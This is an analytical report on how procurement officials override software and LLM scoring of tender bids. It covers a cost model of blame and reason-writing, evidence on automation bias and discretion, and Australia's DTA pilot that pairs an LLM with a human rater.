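A simple invented model shows how these costs might affect an official. Let p be the probability, in her own judgement, that the software's recommendation is wrong. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she suffers blame F. If she overrides a right one, she suffers blame O. Writing reasons costs her w<sub>F</sub> when she follows and w<sub>O</sub> when she overrides. Her expected costs are

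following: p × F + w<sub>F</sub>

overriding: (1 − p) × O + w<sub>O</sub>

She finds overriding cheaper when

p > (O + w<sub>O</sub> − w<sub>F</sub>) ÷ (O + F)

The fraction on the right is her threshold, or how sure she has to be that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it. The units are arbitrary because only the relative sizes of the costs matter.

| Blame for wrongly following | Blame for wrongly overriding | Writing cost if she follows | Writing cost if she overrides | Threshold |
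|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

If an official would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the software and wrongly following it, she overrides once she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she can partly excuse a bad award by saying that she followed the software, her threshold for overriding rises to 71 per cent certainty that the recommendation is wrong. A duty to write reasons only for overrides raises it to 86 per cent. An official who is 80 per cent sure that the software misread the lift company's bid would then leave the mark unchanged, although she would have changed it if she did not have to write reasons.

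Requiring the same reasons for either choice returns the threshold to 0.71, which is still above 0.50 because the blame is unequal. On these numbers, holding officials equally responsible for both mistakes would lower the threshold further, to 0.60, even if only overrides needed reasons. If the burden of writing reasons rose to 4 for overrides alone, with blame of 4 and 10, the threshold would reach 1, and the official would gain nothing by overriding a recommendation she knew to be wrong.

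Some evidence from medicine suggests that people judge the two mistakes differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 US adults judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Ranking bids with software is still unusual in most countries, so procurement officials might not get the same protection yet.

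A high threshold can sometimes help. A panel that changes many correct marks to wrong ones would do less damage if it overrode the software less often, and a duty to give reasons might discourage its weaker objections. The model assumes that officials care only about blame and paperwork, but many also care about whether the hospital gets good lifts. It also assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right award, but the official might choose another poor bid.

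The model's biggest omission is the effect that writing reasons may have on p. An official who has to explain why B deserves only four out of ten for maintenance may open the annexes and find the rota. Her estimate of the probability that the mark is wrong might then rise from 20 per cent to nearly 100, well above even the highest threshold in the table. Or she may find that B has no night shift and become confident that the software was right.

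Suppose an official receives 100 software marks, of which 20 are wrong, and she can't tell which from a quick look. Each mark has a 0.20 probability of being wrong, so she follows all of them and leaves 20 mistakes. If having to write reasons makes her check more carefully, and she identifies 12 of the mistakes with certainty, she corrects those and leaves 8. She would correct them even if she required a 0.86 probability of error before overriding a mark.

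This benefit is more likely if she must give reasons for every mark. If the rule covers only overrides, she can avoid writing anything by accepting each mark after a quick look, and checking more carefully might only leave her with a disagreement to explain in writing. The rule may still make her test a suspicion she already has, but it gives her no reason to look for new ones.

### Do people look harder when they have to explain themselves?

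The evidence comes from simulated cockpits, hiring exercises and courts, so it can only suggest how bid evaluators might behave.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated cockpit again in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would be held accountable for their performance, and varied what they were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. A procurement panel held accountable mainly for meeting its deadline might therefore check automated recommendations no better than a panel that isn't held accountable at all.

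This supports the hope that accountability can raise or lower p for good reasons. But the students had to answer for their performance whether or not they agreed with the aid, so the experiment is weak evidence about a duty that applies only to disagreement. The results for professional pilots were also less clear. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no measurable difference, although those who already felt more accountable checked more and missed less.

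Timing and audience may explain part of the difference. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more carefully if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. They also think more carefully if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and cares more about how they decided than about the result. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that justify what they did.

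An evaluator who writes her reasons after accepting the software's mark may just defend it. Her reasons would probably be more useful if she knew before reading the bid that she would have to write them. They are also less useful if she knows that the person who will read them favours the software, because she can then tell which answer will cause her the least trouble.

Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check an automated recommendation more carefully. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the Box!*, asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They warned one group that the system could make errors and reminded another of its responsibility for the decision. The warning led people to check the information more thoroughly, but the reminder did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable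 applicants. Nobody had to justify a choice in writing, which might have worked better than a reminder, but the result suggests that forms on which an official only ticks a box to accept responsibility may have little effect.

Giving reasons can also make a judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. On average, ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams, but at 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The students who wrote reasons may have concentrated on whatever was easy to put into words. Engineers who mark lift maintenance plans have more expertise than the students and work from published criteria, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Still, an engineer with a justified doubt about a plan might drop the doubt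 because she can't make it as clear as the software's favourable comments.

Court records show that requiring reasons only for overrides doesn't always keep them rare. Kentucky's 2011 bail law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Stevenson found that releases rose, but the increase soon faded.

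Uneven blame is a possible explanation under the model. A judge who releases a defendant because of a low score may face public anger if he commits a violent crime, but few people may notice if she wrongly detains him. If blame is 10 for wrongly following the score and 4 for wrongly overriding it, and writing reasons for an override adds a burden of 2, she overrides when she thinks the chance that the score is wrong is above (4 + 2) ÷ 14, or 0.43. The reasons rule raises this threshold from 0.29, but she still overrides some scores that she thinks are probably right. This explanation is only an interpretation, because the Kentucky data don't measure what judges feared. In procurement, blame more likely discourages overrides, because the firm that loses first place has a strong motive to protest.

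In New Jersey, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell substantially, but the state almost stopped using cash bail at about the same time, so nobody can attribute the fall to the law's duty to give reasons.

In US federal sentencing, by comparison, the duty to give reasons stayed while other rules changed. Judges use fixed rules, not a predictive model, to calculate a recommended range from the offence and the defendant's record. In 2003, Congress required specific written reasons for departing from the range and told appeal courts to review departures afresh. According to the US Sentencing Commission, the share of sentences within the range then reached about 72 per cent. In January 2005, the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in *United States v. Booker*, and the share soon fell to about 62 per cent, although judges still had to explain departures. Other things changed too,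 but the drop suggests that strict review affects behaviour more than having to write reasons does.

### When the software writes the reasons

Rules require written reasons as evidence that someone thought about the decision, but an LLM can now write those reasons. Tillipman calls this a documentation paradox in *Abdicated Judgment*. A tool can produce the narratives, comparison tables and ratings that procurement law generally requires, so the file becomes longer and more precise even if it contains less human judgement.

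Tillipman imagines a source selection authority with too few staff and a tight deadline. An AI tool rates the proposals, writes a fifty-page report and recommends a winner. The official finds no obvious mistake and adopts the report as the official decision. When a losing bidder protests, the US Court of Federal Claims asks whether the agency has shown a rational connection between the facts and its choice, a test from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. The agency can show what the tool produced, but may be unable to explain why the winner's technical advantages were worth the extra money. She adds that the official could reduce this problem by documenting the tradeoff independently and linking it to the published criteria.

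Tillipman's case is hypothetical, but agencies already plan to use AI on the material used to make such decisions. In the solicitation Burr & Forman describe, the US Special Operations Command left final judgements to staff but said that AI might highlight potential strengths, weaknesses and risks in the proposals. US evaluators commonly build their reports from lists of strengths and weaknesses. If the tool leaves a strength off the list, the official may write a careful comparison without considering it.

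Tillipman doesn't want to ban these tools, and accepts that they can organise large files and find tradeoffs that people would miss. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) sees similar benefits, such as finding compliance gaps and inconsistencies, but warns that source selection is more than document processing. Tillipman sets four conditions for a usable output:

- People can read and understand its rationale.
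- It follows the solicitation's evaluation criteria.
- It links each conclusion to the content of the proposal.
- Evaluators can question, revise, supplement or reject it in a way that reflects independent judgement and not cosmetic editing.

These conditions would rule out an unexplained score from a closed system, but they can't guarantee that anyone exercised judgement. The lift company's mark of four for maintenance could meet the first three conditions and still be wrong, because the software missed the annex. The panel would also have to use its power to question the mark, and a polished final report may not show whether it did.

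An agency's ability to override a tool can depend on the software contract. Tillipman notes that commercial licences often deny agencies access to training data, documentation and internal logs. She wants agencies to obtain enough information to understand how a tool applies the criteria, and the practical ability to disregard its output. She argues that agencies often lack the bargaining power to get this because federal policy favours standard commercial products and the General Services Administration has signed government-wide deals with leading AI firms on the firms' usual terms.

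One reply to Tillipman is that officials have long adopted reports written by other people. She quotes *ATSC Aviation* (2019), in which the Court of Federal Claims said that a selection official need not duplicate the evaluation board's analysis or document every detail. GAO took a similar view when Peraton protested a Social Security Administration order that went to Leidos (the Public Contracting Institute gives the date as 8 December 2022). According to PubKGroup, a contract specialist had done most of the work on the award summary, but GAO found that the source selection authority had exercised independent judgement because she had performed the tradeoff herself. It isn't obvious why software may not draft the document under supervision if a specialist may.

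Tillipman answers that an official can ask human evaluators what they meant, tell them to reconsider and call on them to defend their judgement later. This proved useful in the Involve dispute, where one evaluator first gave the firm a score of seven and later agreed to a one. He explained in his witness statement that he had misread part of the requirement, so the judge did not have to rely on the meeting notes alone. An official can also question an LLM about its mark, but its answers are no more reliable than its rationales as an account of what produced the mark.

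Tillipman's answer is less persuasive for some other tools. Anyone can redo a fixed price calculation, so it doesn't matter that the agency can't interview the software. If the agency controls an LLM and has saved the model version, prompt and documents, it can also remove a passage and rerun the evaluation, which it can't do with what a person remembers reading. Human evaluators also leave, forget and describe their reasoning as tidier than it was. Tillipman's objection is strongest when a vendor controls the tool and the agency can neither question it properly nor repeat what it did.

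Software that drafts reasons can also make overriding more work than accepting, even when the rule requires reasons for both. Suppose an official must justify her award whether she chooses the recommended firm A or the second-ranked firm B. If the tool writes the case for A in seconds but she has to write the case for B herself, only overriding requires much writing. With the same unequal blame as before, her threshold for overriding rises from 0.71 back to 0.86. The authority could remove the difference in effort by letting the tool draft the case for B too, but then neither document would show whether she had compared the bids herself.

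## Are contracts better or worse when officials use their discretion?

Suppose an official raises lift company B's maintenance mark from six to seven, writing her own reasons, and B overtakes A. She may have read hundreds of maintenance plans and recognised one that will work, or B's director may be her friend. The file could contain the same marks, the same quotation from the annex and the same sensible reasons in both cases. Economists have long argued about whether public buyers should have this discretion, and they have measured what happened when buyers gained it. None of the procurement studies below involved software advice.

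*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2013), an early draft of a study of Italian public works, sets out the arguments for and against discretion. The argument for it is that a contract can't specify everything that matters. If a hospital can't define careful maintenance in enforceable terms, an open auction on price favours the firm that saves money by being careless. A buyer who can choose which firms to invite can leave that firm out. The buyer can also invite good performers back, which gives them a reason to do more than the contract requires.

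The case against discretion is that a buyer can use it to keep inviting her friends to bid. Strict rules for awarding contracts may not stop corruption, because it can move to a later stage. A firm that plans to bribe the supervising engineer to accept cheap parts can afford to bid low, so it may win an honestly run auction. That contract would look like a success in a study that measures only the winning price.

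### What happened when buyers gained more freedom

The most favourable evidence for discretion comes from a field experiment by Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat in Punjab, Pakistan, with about 600 officers who bought standard goods, such as paper and toner, for public offices. For a randomly chosen group, the government shifted authority from the monitors who approved payments to the officers, giving the officers cash for small purchases and limiting which documents the monitors could demand. Prices fell by about 9 per cent with no loss of quality, and fell further where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a plain-language account of the experiment, argues that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

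*The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016) compared Italian public works on either side of a legal threshold. Between 2000 and 2005, buyers could fairly easily use a restricted procedure for works valued below €300,000, inviting at least 15 firms of their choice. Above that value, they normally had to hold an open auction. Works valued at €295,000 and €305,000 should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden change in results at the threshold probably comes from the change in the rules. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

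Just below the threshold, buyers used the restricted procedure about 14 percentage points more often. They were also about 5 points more likely to award a contract to a firm that had won another from them within a year, against an average of just under 10 per cent. If that whole increase came from the works whose procedure changed, those works were about 35 points more likely to go to a recent winner. Coviello and colleagues found no deterioration in the outcomes they could observe, including the discount on the reserve price, delays and cost overruns, and thought the outcomes might even have improved.

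The finding of "no deterioration" is weaker than it sounds because the estimates are imprecise. For works whose procedure changed, the estimated effect on delay was a reduction of 30 days, with a standard error of 76 days. The true effect could therefore range from about six months less delay to four months more, compared with an average delay of about four and a half months. The rise in repeat winners is also ambiguous, since buyers could have been rewarding good work or favoring friends.

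Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2018) reached a less encouraging conclusion about Italy in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*. In 2011 the government raised the limit for negotiated procedures from €500,000 to €1 million. They studied 9,079 municipal works contracts tendered between 2009 and 2013, with base prices between €200,000 and €800,000, and compared how results changed above and below €500,000 after the reform. Contracts below €500,000 served as the comparison group because buyers could already use negotiated procedures for them.

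The researchers matched each winning firm's managers and shareholders with the official register of local politicians, and counted the firm as connected if any of them had ever held municipal office. About 8 per cent of winners were connected. Greater discretion increased that share and led to winners with lower labour productivity before the award. Fewer firms took part, but the observable characteristics of the participants hardly changed. Buyers were therefore choosing connected and less productive firms from a smaller pool of much the same quality. This result is the closest to an override because it concerns the choice among firms that have already come forward.

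Hungary's figures are the least favourable to discretion. In 2011 it let public buyers invite three firms, instead of holding an open auction, for goods and services expected to cost less than 25 million forints (then about $90,000). Invitation-only and similar procedures rose from about 3.5 per cent of contracts to more than half. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017) estimated that discretion raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowered the productivity of winning firms by 10 to 12 per cent, depending on the model. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also found higher prices, less productive contractors and gains for connected firms.

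Szucs also found signs of buyers' motives. After the reform, some buyers shrank their purchases to qualify for the freer procedure, so many contracts had anticipated values just under the limit. Buyers were willing to give up 25 percentage points more of the contract's value to use that procedure when a politically connected firm took part. An honest buyer might accept a smaller purchase to avoid paperwork, but it is hard to see why she would accept a much smaller one when a connected firm is competing.

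Even so, some discretion was better than none in Szucs's simulations, where the best limit for purchases without an auction was about 6 million forints. A limit that low does little damage because the buyers most eager to avoid auctions, who also tend to choose less productive firms, have to keep their purchases very small to do so.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. When Baltrunaite and colleagues looked at the share of local winners and at cost overruns, as the earlier Italian study had, they found broadly similar results. Their more negative conclusion rests on political connections and productivity, which the earlier study did not examine. But productivity before the award is an indirect measure of what the public received, because a less productive firm might build a good school at the agreed price and earn less from it. The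 Pakistani experiment comes closer to measuring value for money, because a ream of paper is much the same whoever supplies it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to buying lifts, where the main argument for discretion is that quality is hard to specify.

The effect of discretion also depends on institutions, though perhaps not in a simple way. Baltrunaite and colleagues found the harm mainly in municipalities that, before the reform, scored badly on a combined measure of corruption risk, the education of politicians and officials, and transparency. This suggests that a competent and open city could let its officials use their judgement with little harm. But Coviello and colleagues' results did not change when they took account of corruption, social capital and the speed of the courts. They measured these for whole regions, which may be too coarse, since the same region can contain both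 well-run and badly run towns.

The source of the discretion seems at least as important. Punjab's reform shifted power to officers from monitors who were themselves an obstacle to good procurement, while the reforms in Hungary and Italy freed buyers from a requirement to hold open competitions, which had served as a check on them. Officials may also use the same power differently depending on whom they answer to. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian administrations manipulated contract values to stay just below the thresholds when appointed officials led them, but not when elected officials did. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) also found contracts concentrated around such thresholds in the Czech Republic, in *Discretion and political favoritism*.

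If a vendor's model regularly misses annexes, an official who can override it is like the Punjabi officers who were freed from a bad monitor. If the model is accurate and the city has a history of rewarding friends, the power to override it looks more like the Hungarian reform. The authority would need to know how good its software and its staff are, and the software is usually easier to test.

The threshold reforms are also an imperfect comparison because they gave buyers more say over which firms could compete. In the earlier Italian study, a formula then chose the winner from the discounts that firms offered. An official who changes a quality mark acts after every interested firm has bid and has to stay within published criteria. She has less room to exclude rivals, so the higher prices in Hungary may overstate the harm she could do. But unlike a buyer deciding which firms to invite, she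 knows who has bid, what they charge and how many points her favourite needs.

### When people override an algorithm

In private companies, researchers have measured something closer to an override of software. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test. The test gave managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they could ignore. According to an earlier version of the paper, which covered 131 locations, testing made new workers stay about 15 per cent longer.

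Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the test by overruling it. Managers who overruled it more often ended up with worse workers than managers who faced similar applicants and followed the test. A manager who meets an applicant may notice things a test can't measure, such as how she talks to customers. But if managers had overruled the test for reasons like this, those who did so more often should have ended up with better workers. The likely explanation is that managers often overruled the test out of bias or poor judgement. Because the study compares managers' averages, some individual exceptions may still have been good.

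Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) studied a car parts retailer where merchants could override the software's decisions. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. Merchants did better than the software on products in their growth stage, but worse on mature and declining products. The abstract does not explain the difference, but plausibly the software has little sales history to learn from for a newer part, while a merchant may know that a popular car is about to need it.

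The results for growth-stage products are probably the most relevant to an unusual public contract. A model trained on thousands of bids for office cleaning may well assess the next one better than a tired panel, but it will have been trained on few designs for lifts in a working hospital. This would also fit the Zhejiang engineer's worry about innovative designs. The analogy is imperfect, because a retailer finds out within months whether a part sold, so its merchants can learn from their mistakes, while an official may have moved to another department before the lifts start to fail.

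The hiring result applies least well to awards that depend on facts in a long written bid. An engineer who notices a night-shift rota in a bid has found something anyone can check, unlike a manager with a hunch after an interview. The result applies better to marks for innovation or team quality, where the evaluator relies on a general impression. Favouritism could make overrides worse in procurement than in hiring, because a public official may have a good deal to gain from choosing a poor contractor, while a shop manager has little to gain from hiring a poor cashier. On the other hand, officials have to follow published criteria and may be sued by losing bidders, while the firms' managers faced neither constraint.

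Average results also hide the rare case in which an override prevents a disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny each, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. If 99 overrides each cost an authority €1,000 and the hundredth prevents a €500,000 mistake, the average override saves about €4,000, even though 99 of the 100 lost money. A trial with a few dozen overrides could easily include none that prevent such a mistake.

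No published study appears to have measured what happens to public contracts when officials override software.

### Nobody sees how the losing bid would have performed

Suppose a system recommends firm A to supply a hospital's lifts, but the official prefers firm B. Let Y<sub>A</sub> be the cost overrun if A gets the contract and Y<sub>B</sub> the overrun if B gets it. The effect of overriding the recommendation on the overrun is Y<sub>B</sub> − Y<sub>A</sub>, but the authority can observe only one of these numbers because only one firm gets the contract.

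It is tempting to compare contracts in which officials overrode the software with contracts in which they followed it. But officials don't override at random, so the comparison mixes two things:

observed gap = average effect of the overrides + difference between the overridden tenders and the rest

The last term is the difference between how the recommended firms would have performed in the overridden tenders and how they did perform in the others. For example, suppose that contracts awarded after an override go 12 per cent over budget, while those that followed the software go 8 per cent over. If officials mostly intervened in difficult projects, where the recommended firms would have gone 15 per cent over, then the overrides reduced overruns by 3 points, even though the raw comparison suggests they added 4. The 4-point gap is the sum of that effect (−3) and the last term (15 − 8 = 7),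 which procurement files don't record because the recommended firms never carried out the overridden projects.

The error can also make overrides look better than they are if officials step in only on easy projects, where hiring a friend can't do much harm.

In the Hungarian study, winning firms just below the limit were about 32 per cent less productive than those just above it. Buyers who would have chosen weaker firms anyway were the keenest to get under the limit. Once Szucs allowed for this, the effect of discretion itself fell to 10 to 12 per cent, so most of the gap came from which buyers used discretion and what they used it for.

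Hoffman and colleagues could compare applicants whom a manager had passed over with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them, because some of those passed over later got a job with the same firm. The higher-rated applicants stayed longer. Researchers can't make the same comparison in procurement, because a company that loses a contract to install a hospital's lifts doesn't install those lifts a few months later.

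A model that predicts which suppliers will deliver is trained only on firms that past officials chose for contracts. It may therefore have little data relevant to the kinds of firms they always rejected, and its predictions about those firms can look confident even though nobody has tested them.

### Designs that would help

The cleanest way to test the effect of the software's advice is for an authority to run the software on every tender but show the panel its recommendation in only half of them, chosen at random. Any later difference in cost, delay or faults between the two halves would then come from the advice. A large organisation can study overrides during normal operations. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments at Zalando, the online fashion retailer, to measure how managers' overrides of its pricing algorithms affected commercial performance.

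A public authority would find this harder, mainly because it has fewer decisions to study. A common rule of thumb for the number of contracts needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, meaning how widely it normally varies, and d is the difference that the trial should be able to detect. Suppose cost overruns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a better choice of winner reduces them by 5. If the advice changed the winner in every tender, each group would need 16 × 400 ÷ 25 = 256 contracts. But if the advice changes the winner in only one tender in ten, the average difference between the groups shrinks to half a point, and each group needs 25,600. Few authorities buy that much of anything comparable.

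This trial would show whether panels choose better with the software than without it, but not whether their overrides lead to better choices. To learn that, an authority would have to let some panels override the software and forbid others to. A retailer can do this, but a public authority usually can't, because under the law a person is expected to judge the quality marks.

Researchers could get around this by studying panels drawn by lot. China already chooses experts this way for works tenders, and some experts presumably disagree with software more often than others. Researchers could measure how often each expert overrides the software in other tenders, then check whether contracts turn out better when the draw produces a panel of frequent objectors. Because the draw is random, these panels wouldn't get systematically easier or harder projects. The method assumes that frequent objectors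 differ from their colleagues only in how often they override, which is doubtful, since they may also read more carefully or mark more harshly. It also needs experts who feel free to disagree, and Zhejiang's reviews of dissenting experts would discourage overrides, leaving fewer to study.

Scoring the same bids twice can show whether software affects awards, without the long wait for contracts to finish. One panel marks the bids with the software's advice and a separate panel marks them without it, neither seeing the other's marks. Panels can disagree even without software, so the trial also needs pairs of unaided panels. If the aided and unaided panels choose different winners more often than two unaided panels do, the software is affecting awards. The bids can come from old tenders, so the trial needn't delay a real award or give anyone grounds to protest.

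Double scoring can't show which panel was right unless the correct marks are known. For questions of fact, researchers can plant mistakes in the software's report. They could take an old set of lift bids, have the report overlook the rota in one annex and misread a response time in another, and leave the other marks correct. They could then count how many wrong marks a panel corrected and how many correct marks it made wrong. Panels might be more careful in an exercise than when they are busy and have a real deadline, so the results would probably overstate how well they perform.

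Judgements of quality can't be tested with planted cases, because no correct answer is known in advance. Only performance can settle which bid was better. Authorities that share work among several suppliers can observe some of this. If a city appoints three translation agencies and sends each some of the jobs, it sees how the second- and third-ranked firms perform on similar texts. For a fair comparison, it would have to assign the jobs at random, or at least not give the hard ones to its favourite. This works for translation, cleaning or minor repairs, where the jobs are small and alike, but not for a project such as a bridge.

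Any of these designs that relies on contract performance needs honest records of it. Baltrunaite and colleagues found that performance information was missing for many Italian contracts, and more often when buyers had more discretion. An official who overrode the software to help a friend has good reason not to record a late delivery. A trial would need an engineer with no part in the award to inspect the finished work, preferably without knowing which firm the software had recommended.

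## How can evaluation be arranged so that officials can still disagree?

An authority can make disagreement easier by controlling when an evaluator sees the software's output, how much of it she sees, and what happens if her judgment differs from it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which arranges technology purchasing for the federal government, has worked out one such scheme in some detail for admission to a supplier panel, a list of approved firms that government buyers can later ask for quotes. No contract is at stake when the software produces its score, so the results apply only partly to bid evaluation.

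### One person and one program

The DTA's Digital Marketplace Panel 2, for IT labour hire and consulting, draws around 20,000 applications, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. Applicants submit a case study of their earlier work. Normally, two staff members independently rate it from 1 to 5. If their ratings are no more than one point apart, the application goes to a delegate for further review. If the gap is wider, they discuss it with a third person.

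The DTA ruled out evaluation by AI alone. Ben Bildstein, formerly its principal technology adviser, told a Canberra audience that evaluating applications in procurement is "a human's job". Instead, an LLM replaces one of the two raters. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) describes the rules the agency announced that October. When the person and the software give similar scores, the software's score supports the decision. When the scores differ significantly, or the case study gets an unacceptable rating, the agency sets the software's score aside and a second person reviews the application. If the two people still can't agree, the Evaluation Chair decides. The software never marks an application unsuccessful or judges value for money.

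Under these rules, an evaluator who disagrees with the software doesn't have to argue against it. A colleague joins her and the software's score no longer counts. This is far easier on her than Zhejiang's practice of reviewing experts who differ widely from the AI. But disagreement still takes up a colleague's time, and an evaluator who is behind with her work and can see the software's score could avoid the delay by moving her own rating to within a point of it. Pollock doesn't say whether evaluators give their ratings before they see the software's score.

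*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. The DTA's software doesn't fit neatly into either group because, even if the evaluator never sees its score, the score helps determine whether anyone else rates the case study.

The agency tested the idea on 268 past applications. Two people had agreed within one point 81 per cent of the time, while the software and a person did so 84 per cent of the time. The average gap was 0.92 points between two people and 0.76 between the software and a person.

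A difference of three percentage points is about eight applications out of 268. If the two rates came from independent samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points either way, so the software could in fact agree with people slightly less often than they agree with each other. The DTA planned a further test on 6,448 applications, which would reduce the margin to just over one point.

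The DTA's *AI transparency statement* gives no results from that larger test or from live use, and is unclear about when live use began. Its main text describes the AI-assisted model as planned for introduction in February 2026, but its update note of 1 December 2025 lists the model as already in use. ANU Cybernetics, which tracks such statements, found that both passages remained after the latest change, on 1 May 2026. Firms had until 28 November 2025 to apply, according to techpartner.news' *Digital Marketplace Panel 2 invites new sellers*, so the software may well have rated applications in that round. The next round opens in November 2026, as Gliddon (2026) reported in *Digital Marketplace Panel 2 to re-open in November*.

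If 6,448 firms each submit one case study, two-person rating takes 12,896 readings. If software replaces one of the raters and agreement stays at 84 per cent, one person reads all 6,448 case studies and a second person reads only the 1,030 or so on which the first person and the software disagree. That is 42 per cent fewer readings, though the real saving would be smaller because unacceptable ratings also require a second person.

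An authority couldn't safely copy the one-point tolerance into a contract award. Firms applying to join a list don't usually need to beat one another, so an extra point for one does little harm to the rest. In the hospital lift tender, technical quality is worth 30 points. If the panel marked it from 1 to 5 and converted the marks in proportion, one step would be worth six points, three times the gap between bids scoring 82 and 80. The authority would do better to rank the bids twice, once with the evaluator's mark and once with the software's, and call in a second reader if the winner changes.

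### What 84 per cent agreement can hide

Agreement within one point is an easy test to pass on a five-point scale. Suppose a program ignores the case study and always answers 3, and people's ratings are spread as follows.

| Person's rating | Share of applications | Gap from the program's 3 | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | No |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | Yes |
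| 5 | 15% | 2 | No |

Without reading anything, the program produces scores that agree with people's 75 per cent of the time (20 + 30 + 25), with an average gap of 0.95 points. These figures are not far from the DTA's for two people.

A program that always answered 3 would match the software's results exactly if people used the middle of the scale a little more. For example, if they gave 6, 20, 40, 24 and 10 per cent of applications the ratings 1 to 5 respectively, the program would produce 84 per cent agreement and an average gap of 0.76. There is no reason to think that the DTA's model behaves like this, but the two figures can't rule it out. Under the agency's rules, such a program would remove the second reader from most applications without assessing any of them.

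Correlation would reveal the program's flaw, because an answer that never varies can't rise and fall with people's ratings. Correlation was the DTA's third measure, but iTnews gives no figure for it. A small average gap and a weak correlation can occur together in practice. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared an AI judge with human evaluators on 60 answers about science. The average gap was 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the correlation was 0.34.

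Another check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that the raters' habits would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the always-3 program, observed and chance agreement are both 75 per cent, so kappa is 0. Two people who picked ratings at random in the proportions shown in the table would agree within one point 61 per cent of the time. If two human raters actually agreed 81 per cent of the time, their kappa would be (0.81 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.51. They would score much better than the program on kappa, although their raw agreement would be only six percentage points higher.

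LLM judges don't always agree with people as well as people agree with each other. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people compared pairs of answers about health check-ups and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81. The LLM judges agreed with those people at kappas from 0.36 to 0.78.

The software can also work badly for one group even when its average results are good. In *LegalWorld* (2026), an LLM and human raters scored how well simulated lawyers, judges and clients kept to their roles. Their scores were within one point 93 per cent of the time for lawyers, 81 per cent for judges and 57 per cent for clients. The DTA could break down its own results by service type and firm size. It could also count how often the software's score would have changed an admission decision, which matters more to an applicant than the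 average gap. *BenGER* (2026), a test of LLMs on German legal problems, compares pass or fail decisions in this way.

None of these measures reveals an error that the person and the software share. Suppose each overrates 100 of 1,000 case studies by two points, and they give the same rating whenever neither is wrong. If their errors are independent, they both overrate about ten case studies and disagree on about 180, so they agree on about 82 per cent. If polished writing misleads both of them and they share 50 errors, they disagree on only 100 case studies. Agreement rises to 90 per cent, but five times as many errors go unnoticed. Two people can also share errors, and the delegate's later review may catch some. Still, an authority that chose between two programs only by how often they agreed with its staff might pick the one that repeats the staff's mistakes.

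### Six ways to protect a second opinion

Other arrangements act at different moments in the evaluation, and an authority can combine them.

| Arrangement | What it can catch or prevent | What it leaves | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring before seeing the software's result | The software's pull on the evaluator's first mark | Errors that both make | A full human reading of every bid |
| Evidence links for each mark | Invented or misquoted content | Passages the software missed | Following the links |
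| Withholding the overall ranking | Marks adjusted to suit a favoured winner | A wrong mark on one criterion | Very little |
| Planted errors | Evaluators who no longer check | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | Preparing and removing the errors |
| Sampling accepted recommendations | Wrong marks that nobody questioned | Rare errors | A second reading of the sample |
| Logging overrides by official and criterion | Repeated software faults and one-sided corrections | Errors that nobody changed | Analysing the log |

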